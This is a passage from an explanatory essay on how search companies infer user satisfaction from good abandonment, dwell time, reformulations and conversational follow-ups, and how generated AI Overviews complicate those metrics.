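A search company cares less about whether a metric judges each query correctly than about whether it picks the better of two results pages in an A/B test. Machmouchi's *No Interaction as Indicator of Search Satisfaction* describes how Microsoft's search engine Bing approached this problem. Its engineers first treated the presence of certain elements on the page as a sign of success. They then combined offline and online measurement, and later adopted a method based on the searcher's behaviour across the session.

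If a metric counts an abandoned page with a weather box as a success, an engineer can improve it by showing weather boxes to more people, including those who don't want them. Williams and colleagues left features based on the presence of such boxes out of their main model for this reason, even though including them raised its accuracy from 75% to 78% in the user study. Likewise, a metric that counts every abandoned page with a generated overview as a success will always favour showing more overviews.

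Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics*, added a machine-learned measure of good abandonment, based on viewport data, to an existing success metric. They tested it in an A/B experiment with traffic from millions of users. Accounting for good abandonment had a significant effect on the metric, so the correction is large enough to matter, though this alone doesn't prove that the corrected metric is more accurate.

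An invented example shows why it might not be. Suppose a search engine adds a box that answers some queries on the results page, and the classifier has the error rates from the user study above. It then recognises 78% of satisfied abandonments and mistakes 26% of dissatisfied ones for satisfied ones.

| Per 1,000 searches | Old page | New page |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied after a click | 600 | 540 |
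| Abandoned and satisfied | 100 | 180 |
| Abandoned and dissatisfied | 300 | 280 |
| Real satisfaction rate | 70% | 72% |
| Rate if only clicks count | 60% | 54% |
| Rate with the classifier | 75.6% | 75.3% |

The new page is better, but a metric based on clicks shows a serious loss of six points. The classifier removes most of that error but still shows a slight loss, because it misses some of the new successes and had been counting some of the old failures as successes.

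An engineer who knows the error rates can correct for them. On the new page, the classifier accepts 213.2 of the 460 abandoned searches on average, so the real number of satisfied ones is

$$\frac{213.2 - 0.26 \times 460}{0.78 - 0.26} = 180$$

which is right. But the correction works only if the error rates are the same on both pages. They may not be if the new page changes how people read and swipe, which a generated answer almost certainly does. The engineer would then need to collect fresh labels for the new page before trusting the comparison.

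### When the answer on the page is useless

Most of this work took the quality of the answers as given, but Wu, Sanderson and colleagues (2020) varied it in *Providing Direct Answers in Search Results*. They chose 20 questions that people had asked Bing and built several results pages for each. Each question's pages had the same ten links. Some pages also had a direct answer above the links, which was either useful or useless and about 50 words long on average. Thirty people worked through the questions while a camera tracked their eyes.

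Of the 120 sessions with each kind of page, 2 ended without a click when the page had no answer, 17 when it had a useful answer, and 6 when it had a useless one. Wu and colleagues suggest that the 6 sessions may mean people sometimes "over-trust" the answer. They may be right, but the difference of four sessions between pages with a useless answer and pages with none could easily be chance, because the groups were made up of different people and only six people saw the pages without answers.

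Sessions without a click were 2.8 times as common when the answer was useful as when it was useless. With that likelihood ratio, the absence of a click was evidence that the answer was good, at least in this small sample. People also looked at useful answers for longer, an average of 9.5 seconds compared with 6.5 for useless ones.

These useless answers were easy to recognise, however. For a question about the difference between Medicare and Medicaid, two American health programmes, the useless answer was a warning about callers who ask for financial information. Anyone who read it would see the mismatch and move on to the links. A false answer to the right question, such as 145°F as the safe temperature for cooking chicken, gives searchers no reason to click more unless they already know it is wrong, so the ratio should be much closer to 1.

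Satisfaction hardly differed between the pages, averaging 4.31 out of 5 with no answer, 4.43 with a useless answer and 4.51 with a useful one. None of the pairwise differences was statistically significant.

In *Does visual attention help?*, Wu and Zhang (2022) studied good abandonment on phones through an experiment with 43 people and a survey of 1,379. They found that it was often related to how difficult people thought the task was and how much they trusted the search engine. This fits the chicken example, where a trusting searcher stops at the first plausible number, whether or not her trust is well founded. Their model used eye-tracking data to identify good abandonment with a reported accuracy of 97.14%, but search engines don't normally have that data.

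### Applying this research to generated answers

The basic point of the 2009 paper still holds, and it probably applies to more queries now. Li and colleagues ruled out "how to ace an amazon phone interview" as a candidate for good abandonment because the answer needed more detail than snippets could reasonably show. An AI Overview can offer several paragraphs of advice, so the 2009 upper bounds are no longer valid.

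It is harder to tell whether a search has met a need for advice than a need for a fact. Someone who wants an exchange rate either has it or doesn't, but someone preparing for an interview may leave with half of what would have helped her and never find out about the rest. In a related result, Wu and colleagues found that when a page had five answers and the first was useful, 18.3% of sessions on questions with a simple factual answer ended without a click, compared with 6.7% on more complex questions.

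The older research could also largely ignore whether answers were true, because weather and currency boxes were presumably seldom wrong. Suppose one box in 1,000 is wrong, and satisfaction rates are the same as in the earlier invented example, 90% for right answers and 85% for wrong ones. Fewer than one satisfied reader in 1,000 is then misinformed. If one answer in ten is wrong, as in that example, 9.5% of satisfied readers are misinformed. Satisfaction is an equally poor way to detect errors in both cases, but this did no harm with the weather box because there were few errors to detect.

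Generated text is also longer, which makes the screen features less informative. Attributed reading time counts whatever fills the screen as being read. That is reasonable for a small box among links, which the searcher can swipe away or leave in view. But if an overview fills the whole screen for eight seconds, the formula counts eight seconds of reading even if the searcher was looking elsewhere. Swiping suggested dissatisfaction when the answer fitted on the first screen, but it is ambiguous for a long overview because an interested reader has to swipe to finish it.

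*Addressing People’s Information Needs*, a study of search logs, found that inline answers such as flight status took clicks away from ordinary results, and proposed repeat searches as evidence of an answer's value when nobody clicks. Someone who looks up the same flight information every week presumably finds it useful. This measure is less suited to questions people rarely repeat, such as what temperature to cook chicken to. A person who believes a wrong answer may also well return to the same engine with their next question.

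Return to the kitchen, and suppose that this time the searcher types her query, clicks nothing and doesn't search again. At least five things could have happened:

| State | What the searcher did | Satisfied? | Correctly informed by the overview? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and right | Read 165°F and started cooking | Yes | Yes |
| Read and wrong | Read 145°F and started cooking | Yes | No |
| Ignored | Skipped the overview and read 165°F in a snippet below it | Yes | No |
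| Distrusted | Read 165°F, doubted it and took down a cookbook | No | Only if the cookbook persuades her that it was right |
| Given up | Found figures for beef and pork only, and made pasta | No | No |

She might also have been interrupted before reading anything, as in some of the abandonments unrelated to satisfaction.

Screen data can help distinguish some of these cases. If she swiped past the overview in half a second, she probably ignored it, and if she swiped slowly through all the links and left, she may have given up. Asking her a question as she leaves, as Diriye and colleagues did, could identify distrust. But neither method would separate the first two searchers, who would swipe the same way and give the same reply.

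Human judges can miss the difference as well, so a model trained on labels like those Williams and colleagues collected could learn to classify a search that led to undercooked chicken as a success.

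## Dwell time on websites and on the results page

Engineers began to use dwell time because clicks are a noisy measure of satisfaction. Position bias and appealing captions lead people to click on some pages that disappoint them, but someone who stays on a page for a while has presumably found something worth reading.

### Where the 30-second rule came from

In *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search*, Fox, Karnawat and colleagues (2005) used a browser plug-in to collect satisfaction ratings as people searched, and tested whether these were associated with people's behaviour during the search. Dwell time was one of the behaviours that correlated with the ratings. Later researchers credit this study with the rule that a click counts as satisfied if the visit lasts at least 30 seconds.

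Kim, Hassan and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction*, doubted that one threshold could suit every page. One searcher in their data looked up "abdominal aortic aneurysm", spent 55 seconds on a difficult medical page and was dissatisfied. Another wanted to know what to serve with chicken parm and was satisfied after 19 seconds on an easy page. The 30-second rule would wrongly count the first searcher as satisfied and the second as dissatisfied.

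Judges assigned these labels after seeing the clicked page and the queries before and after the click, so strictly the labels record success, not satisfaction. The judges thought 82.8% of clicks had satisfied the searcher. Kim and colleagues then discarded satisfied clicks at random until they made up half of the remaining 3,204, and trained classifiers to tell them from the rest.

A classifier given only dwell time was right 56.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its training could set any cut-offs, so a better threshold than 30 seconds probably wouldn't have helped much. A classifier given the page's topic and reading difficulty and some features of the query, but not dwell time, was right 73.7% of the time. Dwell time became useful when the researchers compared it with typical dwell times for similar clicks, which raised accuracy to about 81%.

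To estimate those typical lengths, they used another 104,000 clicks, half of them satisfied and half not, and found the visit length beyond which satisfied clicks were the more common kind:

| Clicked page | Satisfied clicks more common after |
|---|---|
| Easy to read | about 160 seconds |
| Moderately difficult | about 175 seconds |
| Difficult | more than 200 seconds |
| Computer company's page, for a technical help query | about 210 seconds |

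The threshold was much shorter for shopping pages than for technical help. On moderately difficult pages, the most common length of a dissatisfied visit was about 30 seconds, just long enough for the usual rule to count the visit as satisfied.

Replacing the 30-second threshold with 160 seconds would be a mistake. On an easy page, 160-second visits make up the same share of satisfied clicks as of dissatisfied ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a visit of that length doesn't change the odds that the click was satisfied. In ordinary traffic, those odds stay at about 4.8 to 1. A shorter visit lowers them, but "satisfied" remains the better guess until visits of that length are about 4.8 times as common among dissatisfied clicks as among satisfied ones.

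The thresholds also depend on how Kim and colleagues labelled the 104,000 clicks. They had too many for judges to label, so they counted a click as dissatisfied if a reformulation followed it, and they identified reformulations partly by how soon the next query came. A quick new query therefore made a click's dwell time short and also made the click more likely to count as dissatisfied, so some of the relationship between short dwell times and dissatisfaction comes from the labelling method.

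### What the engine can time

A search engine normally records only what people do on its own pages, so it measures dwell time as the time between a click on a result and the person's next click or query on the search engine. That includes time spent on anything else, such as a phone call. If the person never comes back, there is no dwell time to calculate.

In *Comparing Client and Server Dwell Time Estimates for Click-Level Satisfaction Prediction* (2014), Kim and colleagues compared this estimate with browsing records that people had agreed to share through a Bing toolbar. For one click on a result for "Garfield", the search engine's estimate was 145 seconds and the browser's was 40. They also measured the total time spent on what they called the trail, which is the clicked page and any pages the person reached from it by following links.

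| What the dwell time covers | Satisfied clicks, average | Dissatisfied clicks, average | Accuracy using this time alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything until the next click or query on the search engine | 265 seconds | 179 seconds | 57% |
| The clicked page only | 72 seconds | 68 seconds | 51% |
| The clicked page and the trail from it | 287 seconds | 155 seconds | 60% |

The time people spent on the clicked page was almost useless as a signal of satisfaction. Kim and colleagues suggest that the search engine's cruder estimate did better because it includes time spent on the pages people visited from there. Someone who clicks through to a university's home page and leaves it after five seconds for the admissions page has searched successfully, despite the short visit to the first page.

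### Long visits after an inline answer

All of this research assumed that the searcher went to the website for her answer. If she has already read an inline answer, she might be satisfied with that answer, the website or both, and a long visit can mean different things for each. Wang and colleagues point out that more than 30 seconds on a website may mean that it supplied what the overview had left out, or that the overview made her curious about something she hadn't planned to look up.

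Suppose the overview gives 165°F for chicken and the searcher then spends four minutes on a cooking website. She may have doubted the number, become interested in brining, or needed to know where to put the thermometer, which the overview didn't mention. The website helped her in each case, but the overview clearly met her need only if she went on to read about brining out of interest.

Short visits to websites are ambiguous too. Suppose a searcher reads an answer of 165°F on the results page, clicks a cited source, sees the same figure in the first line and returns after eight seconds. The old rule that short visits signal dissatisfaction counts this click as a failure, even though she has confirmed the answer.

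Wang and colleagues tested a rule of thumb based on dwell time against people's ratings of the overview. The correlation was about 0.20 in their laboratory study and 0.29 in 1,318 searches from a commercial engine's logs. Both correlations are weak, though some models do better by using dwell time as one of several inputs.

The inline answer also affects which visits take place at all. Suppose that a set of searches leads to 60 clicks. Twenty are quick lookups of 15 seconds each and 40 are long reads of 90 seconds each, so the average visit lasts

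$$\frac{20 \times 15 + 40 \times 90}{60} = 65 \text{ seconds}$$

The engine then adds an inline answer, which makes the 20 lookups unnecessary. The 40 long reads remain, and the average rises to 90 seconds although no page has improved and nobody has read anything for longer. This is a selection effect. The table compares it with two other things the answer might do:

| | Clicks | Average visit | Visits of 30 seconds or more | Their share of clicks |
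|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inline answer | 60 | 65 seconds | 40 | 67% |
| Answer replaces all the lookups | 40 | 90 seconds | 40 | 100% |
| Answer replaces half of each kind | 30 | 65 seconds | 20 | 67% |
| Answer replaces all the lookups and half the long reads | 20 | 90 seconds | 20 | 100% |

The average visit length and the share of long visits are the same in the second and fourth rows, even though websites lose little of value in the second and half their readers in the fourth. To distinguish the two cases, we need the number of long visits for a fixed number of searches.

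### The dispute over click quality

Google has used this kind of argument to defend AI Overviews. In August 2025, its head of Search wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025) that total unpaid clicks from Google to websites were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier. She also said that average click quality had increased and that Google was sending "slightly more quality clicks" than before. She defined quality clicks as those where people don't quickly click back, which she called a typical sign of interest in the website.

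Reid's explanation is partly the selection effect. Someone who asks when the next full moon is may be satisfied with the overview and not click, while people with other questions still click to learn more. She also says people are searching more and asking longer questions. But she gives no figures and doesn't say how quick a return has to be to count.

The June 2026 revision of Agarwal and Sen's paper tested the selection effect directly. If overviews mainly remove quick, low-value visits, then hiding them should bring those visits back, and clicks in the hidden-overview group should look worse on average. For queries that had an overview, the researchers compared three things, which PPC Land describes:

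- whether the person used the back button to return to the results page
- whether the visit was a bounce, meaning that it lasted less than ten seconds with no further interaction
- how long the person spent there in total

Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality* reports that none of the three measures differed significantly between the groups. About four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results page, whether or not people saw the AI Overview, and roughly 18% of visits were bounces. The paper it covers, which has not completed peer review, calls this "at odds with the view that AIOs primarily eliminate low-engagement website visits".

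This result is strong evidence against the claim that most of the lost clicks were worthless, but only weak evidence that they were exactly as good as the rest. On the June figures, 100 searches led to 37 clicks with the overview and 62 without it, so 25 clicks were lost. At a bounce rate of 18%, about 7 of the 37 would be bounces. If the 25 extra clicks in the hidden-overview group had all been bounces too, that group would have had 32 bounces in 62 clicks, or 51%. If their bounce rate had been twice that of the other clicks, the group's rate would have been about 25%. These pages produced about 14,000 clicks in the two groups together, so the researchers would probably have detected a gap of seven points. But if the extra clicks had a bounce rate of 23%, the group's overall rate would be only 20%, a difference the researchers could easily have missed.

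Search Engine Journal also reports that Reid has said overviews reduce "bounce clicks". She is right on these figures, where bounces fall from about 11 per 100 searches to 7, but longer visits fall by a similar proportion, from about 51 to 30. This pattern is closest to the third row of the table, where the answer replaces half of the bounces and half of the longer visits.

Equal averages could mislead if an overview removed quick visits to look something up but prompted quick visits to check its claims. The bounce rate could then stay the same while the reasons for bouncing changed, and none of the three measures would distinguish a lookup from a check.

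Reid's claim also rests on a different comparison from the experiment's. She compared one year's clicks with the previous year's, across all of Google's users and devices. People may have asked more complicated questions in the second year, which could have made the average visit longer even if the overviews had no effect. Agarwal and Sen compared the same kinds of queries in the same weeks, with and without the overview.

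Agarwal and Sen's figures can also be reconciled with Reid's stable total. They imply that overviews cut clicks across all searches by about a sixth, so total clicks would be unchanged if people made about a fifth more searches than they would have without overviews. A smaller increase would be enough to explain Reid's total, because Google was already showing overviews at the start of the year she describes.

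If Google published its data and its threshold for a lasting visit, readers could learn how many lasting visits websites receive, but a comparison between years can't show how overviews affected that number. The experiment can show the effect for its participants, though not for people on phones, and Agarwal and Sen warn that time spent on a web page is prone to measurement error. Google could settle most of the dispute by running the same experiment on its own users and publishing the number of quality clicks per search in each group.

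Neither side measured whether people were satisfied with the websites. A return to the results page may mean that the website was poor, or that the searcher wanted a second opinion. Someone who opens three links in new tabs can return to the results without using the back button.

### Timing what people read on the results page

If a searcher doesn't click, the only dwell time available is on the results page. The total time there is a poor guide to satisfaction, as Williams and colleagues found on phones. Knowing which part of the page the searcher had in view is more useful.

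Lagun, Hsieh and colleagues (2014), in *Towards Better Measurement of Attention and Satisfaction in Mobile Search*, tested whether data from a phone's viewport could measure searchers' attention and satisfaction. They recruited 30 people and excluded six because the eye tracker didn't work well for them. A script on each results page recorded which part of the page was on the screen, while the eye tracker recorded where the person was looking.

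Participants couldn't change the queries. The researchers varied the task so that the same panel of facts was relevant to some tasks and not others. For the query "university of cambridge", for example, the panel was relevant to finding the number of students in 2012 but not to finding the university's ranking. One of the ordinary snippets always contained the answer. After each task, participants rated the results from 1 to 7.

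People who were dissatisfied with an answer scrolled past it more and spent more time on the results below it. This behavior is easier to interpret than total time, because someone who got what they needed from the answer has little reason to keep reading the links below.

Lagun and colleagues found that the time a result spent on the screen had a correlation of 0.7 with the time people spent looking at it, even though three or four results were usually visible at once. People also looked mostly at the top half of the screen. An engineer might use these findings to estimate which paragraph of a long overview someone is reading, but would first have to check the method with an eye tracker, because Lagun and colleagues studied short answers and fact panels.

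In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 36 people in Melbourne as each did ten tasks on a computer, using copies of Google results pages with generated overviews. Participants engaged significantly more with the overview than with the links below it. Position may explain part of the difference, because the overview was always at the top, where people look most even when the results there are irrelevant. The researchers had also removed the links inside the overviews, so participants had nothing to click there.

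While planning the study, the research team noticed that people took longer over the tasks if the researcher stayed in the room, so the researcher left for the real sessions. Reading time can change for reasons unrelated to the page.

Search Engine Land's *What to do now that AI Overviews turned search into reading sessions* (2026), by search marketing adviser Kevin Indig, describes the largest recent dataset, about 846,000 American search sessions. Without an AI Overview, the share of people still on the results page after 21 seconds ranged from 12% for navigational searches to 32% for local ones. With an overview, it was between 42% and 48.5% for every type of search. Indig concludes that overviews turn all searches into reading sessions.

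That may be partly true, but clicking a link is one of the main ways to leave a results page, and overviews reduce clicks. Suppose that everyone who clicks does so within 20 seconds, and everyone else keeps the page open for a minute. If the number who click falls from 80 in 100 to 55, the share still on the page at 21 seconds rises from 20% to 45%, even if nobody reads for longer. Queries with overviews also differ from those without. Search Engine Journal reports that Google had an overview for 15% of navigational queries in Agarwal and Sen's sample, and those queries were probably not typical. Someone who types "gmail" wants to leave the results page at once, while someone who types "gmail not loading" may want to read it.

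In an earlier study by Indig and Eric van Buskirk, 70 people did eight search tasks and spent an average of 31 seconds on an overview, according to PPC Land (2025). An engineer who applied the 30-second rule to overviews would count a read of average length as a success, whether or not the reader was satisfied.

In the same study, 88% of people clicked "Show more", but the median scroll depth was 30% of the overview. (PPC Land also gives an average of 75%, which seems inconsistent with the averages of 54% on phones and 29% on computers in the same article.) People scrolled further on average for health questions (52%) than for promotional codes (34%). PPC Land attributes this to people checking information that mattered more to them. If so, deeper reading reflected how much was at stake and possibly some doubt about the answer.

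### Absorbed, confused or still looking for the number

Consider four overviews for the chicken query, read by someone who gets through four words a second:

| Overview | What the reader does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 60 clear words | Reads it once | 15 seconds |
| The same facts in 160 words, with the temperature at the end | Reads until she finds it | 40 seconds |
| 60 words that give both 165°F and 145°F without saying which is for chicken | Reads it two or three times | 40 seconds |
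| 160 words that also explain how to use the thermometer | Reads it all with interest | 40 seconds |

The second reader spent 25 seconds on padding, the third is confused and the fourth is absorbed, but a log of total time shows 40 seconds for all three. The first reader has the shortest time and may be the most satisfied. If the company rewarded its engineers for long reading times, they could lengthen those times by putting the temperature last.

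Dividing the time by the number of words distinguishes the third reader, who takes 0.67 seconds per word while the others take 0.25. A rate this slow may mean that she is rereading, or that she stepped away from the screen. On a longer overview, scrolling back up would be another sign of rereading. The second and fourth readers have the same rate and reach the same point, so the engineer needs to change the text to tell them apart. She could show a random half of searchers a shorter version that makes the same claims. If they read for less time and are no more likely to search again or click, the removed words were probably padding.

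## Query reformulation and follow-up questions

A second query can be more informative than reading time because it contains words the searcher chose. If someone searches for "chicken safe internal temperature" and then adds "celsius", an engineer can guess what the first results page lacked. The traditional method was cruder because it counted any similar query soon after the first as a sign of failure.

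### Why a quick, similar query counted as failure

Much of the evidence for that reading comes from Microsoft, where Hassan, Shi and colleagues tested whether the next query could predict satisfaction better than clicks (*Beyond Clicks*, 2013). In one of their examples, someone searched for "greenfield, mn accident", clicked a result about a 2010 accident and stayed for 36 seconds, which the 30-second rule counts as success. But a fatal accident had happened in the town the day before, and the same person then searched for "woman dies in a fatal accident in greenfield, minnesota".

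The researchers started with a week of search logs, in which 67% of queries had another query after them. They called the next query "quick" if it came within five minutes, and "overlapping" if it shared at least one word with the first, ignoring words such as "the". The logs contained no ratings, so they used clicks of 30 seconds or more as a rough sign that the first query had gone well. The table shows how often the first query led to such a click, relative to the average for all pairs:

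| Next query | No shared word | Shared word |
|---|---|---|
| Within five minutes | 20% above average | 30% below average |
| After more than five minutes | 1% below average | 40% above average |

When a query shared a word with the one before it, this was a sign of dissatisfaction if the second query came quickly, but of satisfaction if it came later. For example, someone who searches for "christmas crafts for kids" and later for "easy snowman christmas crafts" probably liked what she found the first time.

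For a better test, the researchers took pairs of consecutive queries from a commercial search engine's logs from mid-2011. At least three judges decided whether the first query in each pair had satisfied the searcher, based on the queries, the results pages, the clicks and the rest of the session. Other judges decided whether the second query was a reformulation. The researchers then discarded some of the more common kind of pair to balance the sample, which left about 6,000 pairs.

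They also needed software that could recognise a reformulation. The queries "weather in new york city" and "hotels in new york city" share four of their five words but express different needs, so the software compared phrases instead of just counting shared words. It treated "new york city" as one unit, which meant that these two queries shared only half of their phrases. It also allowed for misspellings and related words, and used the time between the queries and the similarity of their search results. Its classifications matched the judges' labels on 87% of pairs, compared with 77% for a simple rule that required 35% of the words to match and a gap of no more than five minutes.

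The researchers then compared several ways of predicting whether the first query had satisfied the searcher:

| Sign of satisfaction | Accuracy | Satisfied queries identified | Dissatisfied queries identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any click | 39% | 64% | 22% |
| A click of 30 seconds or more | 56% | 50% | 60% |
| No reformulation | 79% | 97% | 68% |
| Classifier using clicks and reformulation | 84% | 81% | 86% |

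These rates imply that the judges considered the searcher dissatisfied in roughly 60% of queries, so assuming dissatisfaction every time would have been right more often than either rule based on clicks. But the sample put the click rules at a disadvantage because it included only people who searched again within 30 minutes. It left out everyone who clicked a good result and stopped searching, and the click rules are most accurate in those cases.

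Adding click data to reformulation data improved accuracy by five percentage points but raised balanced accuracy only from 83% to 84%, so most of the useful information was already in the second query.

The software detected a reformulation after 68% of dissatisfied queries and 3% of satisfied ones, a likelihood ratio of about 24 in favour of dissatisfaction. That ratio is probably too high, because the judges who decided whether the searcher was satisfied could see the second query. A judge who sees someone rephrase a query tends to conclude that the first attempt failed, even if the searcher was satisfied.

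*Beyond Clicks* also analyses 7,628 search tasks, each a single information need that could take several queries. The 218 participants rated their satisfaction with their own tasks. They were satisfied with 90% of tasks that took one query, 81% of those that took two and 71% of those that took five. Among tasks of up to five queries, 29% of the satisfying ones and 49% of the unsatisfying ones took more than one query, a ratio of only 1.7. The two ratios measure different things, since a searcher whose first query fails can still succeed with the second. But counting every task with a second query as a failure would misclassify most of those tasks.

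The wording of the queries helped separate the successful tasks from the unsuccessful ones. Consecutive queries tended to resemble each other in unsuccessful tasks, while people in successful tasks often picked up a new term from a page they had read. For example, someone looking for practice material for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, found the name "powerprep" on a website and used it in the next query.

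### Struggling or exploring

Long sessions are harder to interpret because people also search repeatedly when they are enjoying a subject. For *Struggling or Exploring?* (2014), Hassan, White and colleagues took 3,000 sessions from Bing's March 2013 logs, each with at least three different queries on one subject. Paid judges classed 40% as exploring (open-ended learning about a topic with several sides), 36% as struggling (having trouble finding particular information) and 23% as exploring with some struggle.

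In one exploring session, a searcher went from "career development advice" to "employment issues articles" and later to "what is a resume". In one struggling session, a searcher kept asking, in slightly different words, whether H&R Block's tax software would work for more than one year.

Exploring sessions averaged 4.50 different queries and struggling sessions averaged 4.36, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the number of queries couldn't be used to tell them apart. Similarity to the first query was more useful. It fell as people explored, because they dropped old terms and added new ones, but stayed high when they struggled. Explorers also clicked more results later in the session and tended to spend longer on them.

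A classifier that used the whole session to distinguish struggling from exploring was right 82% of the time, compared with 64% for labelling every session as exploring. Accuracy was 74% with only the first query, its topic and what other people had done after the same query, and 80% with the first three queries. Searches for software downloads more often led to struggling, and shopping for clothes more often led to exploring.

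Distinguishing exploring sessions from struggling ones also helps measure success. The judges rated more than three-quarters of exploring sessions as successful, compared with fewer than half of struggling ones. When Hassan and colleagues added the predicted session type to an existing model of search success, its accuracy rose from 71% to 74%. It reached 77% when they used the judges' labels instead.

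These are still outsiders' opinions, and the researchers acknowledge that their classifier may have learned what judges look for instead of what the searcher experienced. Odijk, White and colleagues (2015) point out in *Struggling and Success in Web Search* that struggling leaves people frustrated and dissatisfied even if they eventually find what they need.

### A second query after an inline answer

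Inline answers already complicated this research in 2013. *Beyond Clicks* discusses the query "chiropractor", which many people quickly followed with a similar one, such as "what is a chiropractor". If the engine added a definition to the results page, good abandonment would reduce clicks, but reformulations would also fall, correctly suggesting that the page had improved.

The paper also has an example where both signals fail. Someone looking up the heights of several celebrities types "how tall is" with a different name each time. If each results page shows the height, she has no reason to click. The log then contains a series of quick, similar queries with no clicks, although every query succeeded.

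A generated overview gives people more reasons to search again because it makes more claims and offers more detail. Suppose the searcher types "chicken safe temperature", reads the overview and searches again within a minute:

| Second query | Likely reason | Did the overview fail her? |
|---|---|---|
| "chicken safe temperature celsius" | It gave only Fahrenheit | Partly |
| "chicken safe fridge temperature" | She meant storage, and it answered about cooking | Yes, though her query was unclear |
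| "usda chicken temperature" | She wants to check the number | Perhaps not |
| "how to brine chicken" | The overview mentioned brining and she became curious | No |
| "chicken temperature just the number" | The answer was too long | Only in its presentation |

Each of the five second queries shares a word with the first query in its pair, so a rule that required one shared word and a gap of under five minutes would count all five as failures. An engineer would need a different fix for each case except the curious searcher's, which needs no fix.

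The query about the USDA is the most relevant to correctness, but it is also ambiguous, because a cautious cook might type it whether the answer said 165°F or 145°F. It is evidence of an error only if people check wrong answers more often than right ones.

New terms in a follow-up query are also harder to interpret. In the older research, a term picked up from a page suggested that the searcher had learned something. But after an overview that gives 145°F, she might type "is 145 safe for chicken", using the overview's number to question its answer.

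Wang and colleagues describe a case from a commercial search engine that asked people to rate the overview and give reasons. Someone searched for "Conference poster layout", had the overview on screen for 42.6 seconds and then searched for "Two-column poster, color scheme". In the feedback form, the person ticked "Too Verbose" and left "Not What I Wanted" blank, even though by the usual logic the second query means the overview didn't provide what they wanted.

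The form showed reasons for dissatisfaction only to people who gave a rating of 3 or lower out of 5, so this person wasn't happy with the overview. The rule would have correctly predicted the low rating but misidentified its cause. An engineer who relied on it might have added a paragraph on colour schemes to an overview that was already too long. Wang and colleagues' own model, STaRS, treated the long viewing time as a possible sign of wordiness and the second query as a good sign, because the person seemed to have adopted the recommended layout.

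How this case is classified also depends on the definition of "similar". The two queries share only the word "poster". The one-word rule would treat them as similar and record a failure. The simple rule in *Beyond Clicks* would record a new search, because "poster" is at most a quarter of the words in the longer query and the rule required 35%.

This is a single case that the researchers chose as an illustration. Their wider results suggest that the old rules are weak guides to satisfaction with overviews. A rule of thumb based on clicks and reformulations correlated with people's ratings at 0.23 in the laboratory study and 0.18 in the commercial logs.

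### Follow-up questions in a conversation

In a conversational interface such as AI Mode, the searcher can reply to the answer directly. Her reply may be much clearer than a second query, but only if the engineer separates the different kinds of reply:

| Follow-up | Kind | What it suggests about the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "No, 145 is for pork" | Explicit correction | She thinks it is wrong |
| "Where does that number come from?" | Request for a source | She doubts it, or needs to convince someone else |
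| "Is that for thighs too?" | Clarification | It left something out, or she has thought of a further detail |
| "What goes well with roast chicken?" | New topic | She has what she needed, or has given up on the first question |
| "Thanks" | Acknowledgement | She is probably satisfied |

Only the correction is directly about whether the answer is true. A request for a source is about the evidence for the answer, and is closer to a question about faithfulness.

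The old similarity measures work badly here because people in a conversation can leave out what both sides already know. "Are you sure?" clearly expresses doubt, but it shares no words with the original query, "chicken safe internal temperature", so software that looks for shared words would treat it as unrelated. "What goes well with roast chicken?" shares a word with the original query but expresses no doubt.

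Some follow-ups answer a question in the model's previous response. If that response included a question about whether a user is cooking chicken breasts or thighs, and she types "thighs", she isn't complaining that the answer was incomplete. An engineer who reads her message without the one before it could easily count it as a reformulation.

Follow-ups also take less effort than new searches because the searcher doesn't have to repeat the subject. People may therefore ask more further questions in a conversation than they would with a page of links, even if the answers are just as good.

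Buttons with suggested questions make it even easier to ask a follow-up. Suppose 20 in 100 searchers type a follow-up, and the company then adds three suggestions below each answer. If 25 now click a suggestion and 15 type their own question, follow-ups have doubled from 20 to 40, although the answers are the same. Typed questions have fallen from 20 to 15 because some people found a suggestion close to what they had planned to ask.

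Engineers should at least record whether people typed a follow-up question or clicked a suggested one. Hassan and colleagues did this for ordinary search, reasoning that someone who clicks a related search is more likely to be exploring. A clicked suggestion is in the search company's words, so it reveals less about what the searcher thought of the answer. It is also unlikely to be a correction, since few companies would suggest a question that corrects their own answer.

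An engineer comparing two versions of an answer needs to keep the number and position of the suggested follow-up buttons the same. Even that may not be enough if the model writes the suggestions to fit each answer, because one version could get more follow-ups if its suggestions were more tempting.

### When one conversation counts as one search

These problems affected the third group in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the 295 people whose searches all went to AI Mode. The extension recorded everything they typed, but the researchers had to decide what to count as a search. They counted the first query in each conversation and assigned all later messages and clicks to it. This gave them 12,507 searches in two weeks.

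The April draft compares all searches in the three groups, whether or not Google had an overview for them:

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside clicks per search | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Zero-click searches | 60% | 50% | 70% |

If someone asks three questions about chicken and clicks one link, that counts as three searches on the ordinary results page, with 0.33 clicks per search and two zero-click searches. In AI Mode, it counts as one search with one click. Counting this way makes AI Mode look better for websites than counting each question separately would, but AI Mode still had the fewest clicks.

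The method has a more serious drawback for studying follow-up questions, which is that it hides them. The AI Mode group made about 42 recorded searches per person assigned to it, compared with about 91 in the other two groups. If nobody had dropped out, an average of just over two questions per conversation would explain the difference. People may also have searched less or left the study early. These explanations can't be separated using the total alone, and a lower count doesn't mean that people needed fewer attempts to get an answer.

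Many people left. Some uninstalled the extension, and others installed a different one that added a code to their Google searches to restore a plain list of web links, which the researchers also counted as leaving. Both actions are fairly clear signs of dissatisfaction, although neither identifies a particular bad answer.

The AI Mode group's average scores on the three survey questions about Google Search were between 2.9 and 3.2 out of 5, about a point below the other groups'. These results include only people who stayed for the full two weeks. Those who disliked AI Mode most had probably dropped out by then, so Agarwal and Sen think the average experience was, if anything, worse than these scores indicate.

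Dropout could affect the click figures in the opposite way. If the people most interested in visiting websites dropped out, the rest would click less than the original group would have. AI Mode might then appear to reduce clicks more than it did.

The experiment also made people use AI Mode for every search. Someone who typed "gmail" to reach her email got a conversation instead of a list of links. People who choose AI Mode for a complicated question may like it much more, so the low scores are evidence against using it for every search but only weak evidence about the quality of its answers.

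### Whether more searching means more satisfaction

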